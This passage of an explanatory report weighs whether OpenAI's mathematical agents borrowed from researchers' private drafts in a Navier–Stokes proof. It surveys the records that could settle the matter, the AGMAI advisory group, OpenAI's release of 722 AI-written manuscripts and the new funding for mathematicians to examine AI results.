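Rarity is harder to judge, because an approach that is rare among people may not be rare among machines. A mathematician who spends three years on an unpopular method risks having nothing to show for it, so most choose something more promising. Thousands of agents can try unpopular methods in parallel, and little is lost if most of them fail. OpenAI says it encouraged its groups of agents to explore different approaches. That few people were working on forced blow-up is therefore weaker evidence against the agents than it would be against a rival mathematician.

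Access to a researcher's work makes borrowing possible but doesn't prove that it happened. OpenAI's systems received Buckmaster's drafts and Thom's conversations, and Claude received Mestre's drafts. But millions of people type their work into these products, and most of it presumably has no visible effect on anyone's discovery.

If OpenAI's agents did find blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force, they solved a version of the problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not. That would support OpenAI's case by showing that the system could do original work on this kind of question, but the system could still have drawn on the drafts when it moved on to Navier–Stokes.

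Stronger evidence would come from details that have no mathematical reason to match. Mapmakers used to add imaginary streets so that they could recognise copies, and a shared mistake can reveal copying in a proof in the same way. Coincidence would be hard to believe if OpenAI's paper and the private drafts shared an unnecessary detour, an odd choice of constants or an error that appeared in no other published work. Buckmaster and Alpöge could look for such matches themselves, since they have their drafts and OpenAI has published its proof. Finding none would not clear OpenAI entirely, because a model can pick up a strategy and reproduce it in a different form.

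### Records that would settle more

TNW lists three facts that would help settle the Navier–Stokes question: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The following list draws on these, Thom's requests and the researchers' own papers.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Type of account and privacy settings | User and company | Whether the company's rules allowed training on the conversations |
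| Training data for each version of the model | Company | Whether the conversations, or text derived from them, were included |
| Saved versions of the model | Company | Whether a version without that data could find the same idea |
| Prompts, agents' messages and pages opened | Company | What hints people gave, and what the agents read |
| Dated drafts and messages | Researchers | Which ideas existed when, and which details match |

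The account settings are the easiest thing to check first. If they excluded training on the account's data, and the company can show that it followed them, the suspicion about training largely disappears. If they allowed it, somebody would have to search the training data. A match would show that the model could have got the idea from that data, but it might still have found the idea without using it.

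OpenAI could investigate that last question by giving the same problem to a saved version of the model from before the conversations entered the training data. If that version solved it, the conversations were not necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because earlier versions are usually weaker at everything and the search depends on chance and a very large amount of computing.

Public documents provide far less than this. OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the public datasets used for Astra in categories such as reference materials and scientific content, which are too broad to identify a particular paper or conversation. Mossel's proposal for a searchable copy of the training data, described earlier, would help more, but publishing everyone's private conversations to trace a few of them would do more harm than the problem it is meant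 to solve. An independent examiner with confidential access seems more practical. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

Courts could order a company to hand over such records, but a researcher would first need a legal claim. Im considers several and finds each uncertain. The terms of service, which the company writes, may permit it to keep what users type. Some courts treat privacy policies as notices rather than contracts. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, and a court might decide that typing it into a chatbot gave up that secrecy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose privacy promises mislead people, but that would not necessarily give a mathematician credit for a theorem.

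Researchers have full control only over their own records. Mondaq's *AI, Attribution And A Race To Solve Decades Long Maths Problems* advises people who use AI in research to record from the first day who defined the problem, who made the important decisions and who checked the output. Such a record can show that a person's work was independent, which may matter as much to someone accused of borrowing from a model as to someone who suspects a model borrowed from them.

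### The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 further open problems. It also introduced AGMAI, a group of outside mathematicians who would advise on how to release such results. AGMAI is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

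The group's members say that OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board, and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group and invite the others. Some newspapers reported instead that OpenAI had formed the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members receive no payment and that nobody else takes part in their discussions. They have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from a duty of confidentiality. He writes that the original impetus for the group was OpenAI's response to a critical statement by mathematicians, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

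The group publishes its recommendations on its website and can offer them to any AI company, but it cannot make a company follow them. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, adds that it will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue its mathematical research. Its stated purpose covers the responsible presentation and release of results, and its first task was to advise on the results still to come, so it does not offer Thom, Miller or Buckmaster a ruling on what has already happened.

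### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published those results on 6 October on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 "families", each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because several manuscripts can concern the same problem.

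Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and to avoid turning discoveries into marketing. OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published estimates of the computing power, the number of problems attempted, Lean versions of many proofs, and shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Those omissions matter for credit because readers would look in the prompts for hints that came from a person.

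The repository has protocols for revising papers and citations. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so a mathematician who finds an earlier source can have it added, and others can see that it was once missing. This would have helped in August. Thom says that neither the announcement nor the paper gave contact details, and that he could respond early only because Sellke had sent him a draft. To quote the "no progress" wording later, he had to link to an archived copy of the page.

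The protocols still leave most of the searching to other people. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study often needed more than an hour to search for the sources of one short proposal. At one hour each, 722 manuscripts would take one person 18 weeks of full-time work, and research mathematics would probably take far longer. Specialists would have to do this for papers they did not ask for, as a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained. It accused OpenAI of plagiarism over Navier–Stokes and of a total lack of respect for the norms of research, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat*. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases, which would shift some of the work back to the company.

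On 15 October OpenAI announced that it would contribute $5 million to a new initiative by the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics. The foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI are together providing $15 million in funding and resources. The initiative will pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI. Examining a result could include tracing its sources, although OpenAI did not mention this in its announcement.

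None of these measures covers unpublished work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that a mere rumour of progress can now set off a huge AI effort that overtakes the original project, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. Willison compares this with computer security, where word of an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it. A mathematician who wants to avoid Buckmaster's position can keep drafts out of commercial chatbots or use an account whose terms exclude training, though neither precaution would have stopped the rumour.
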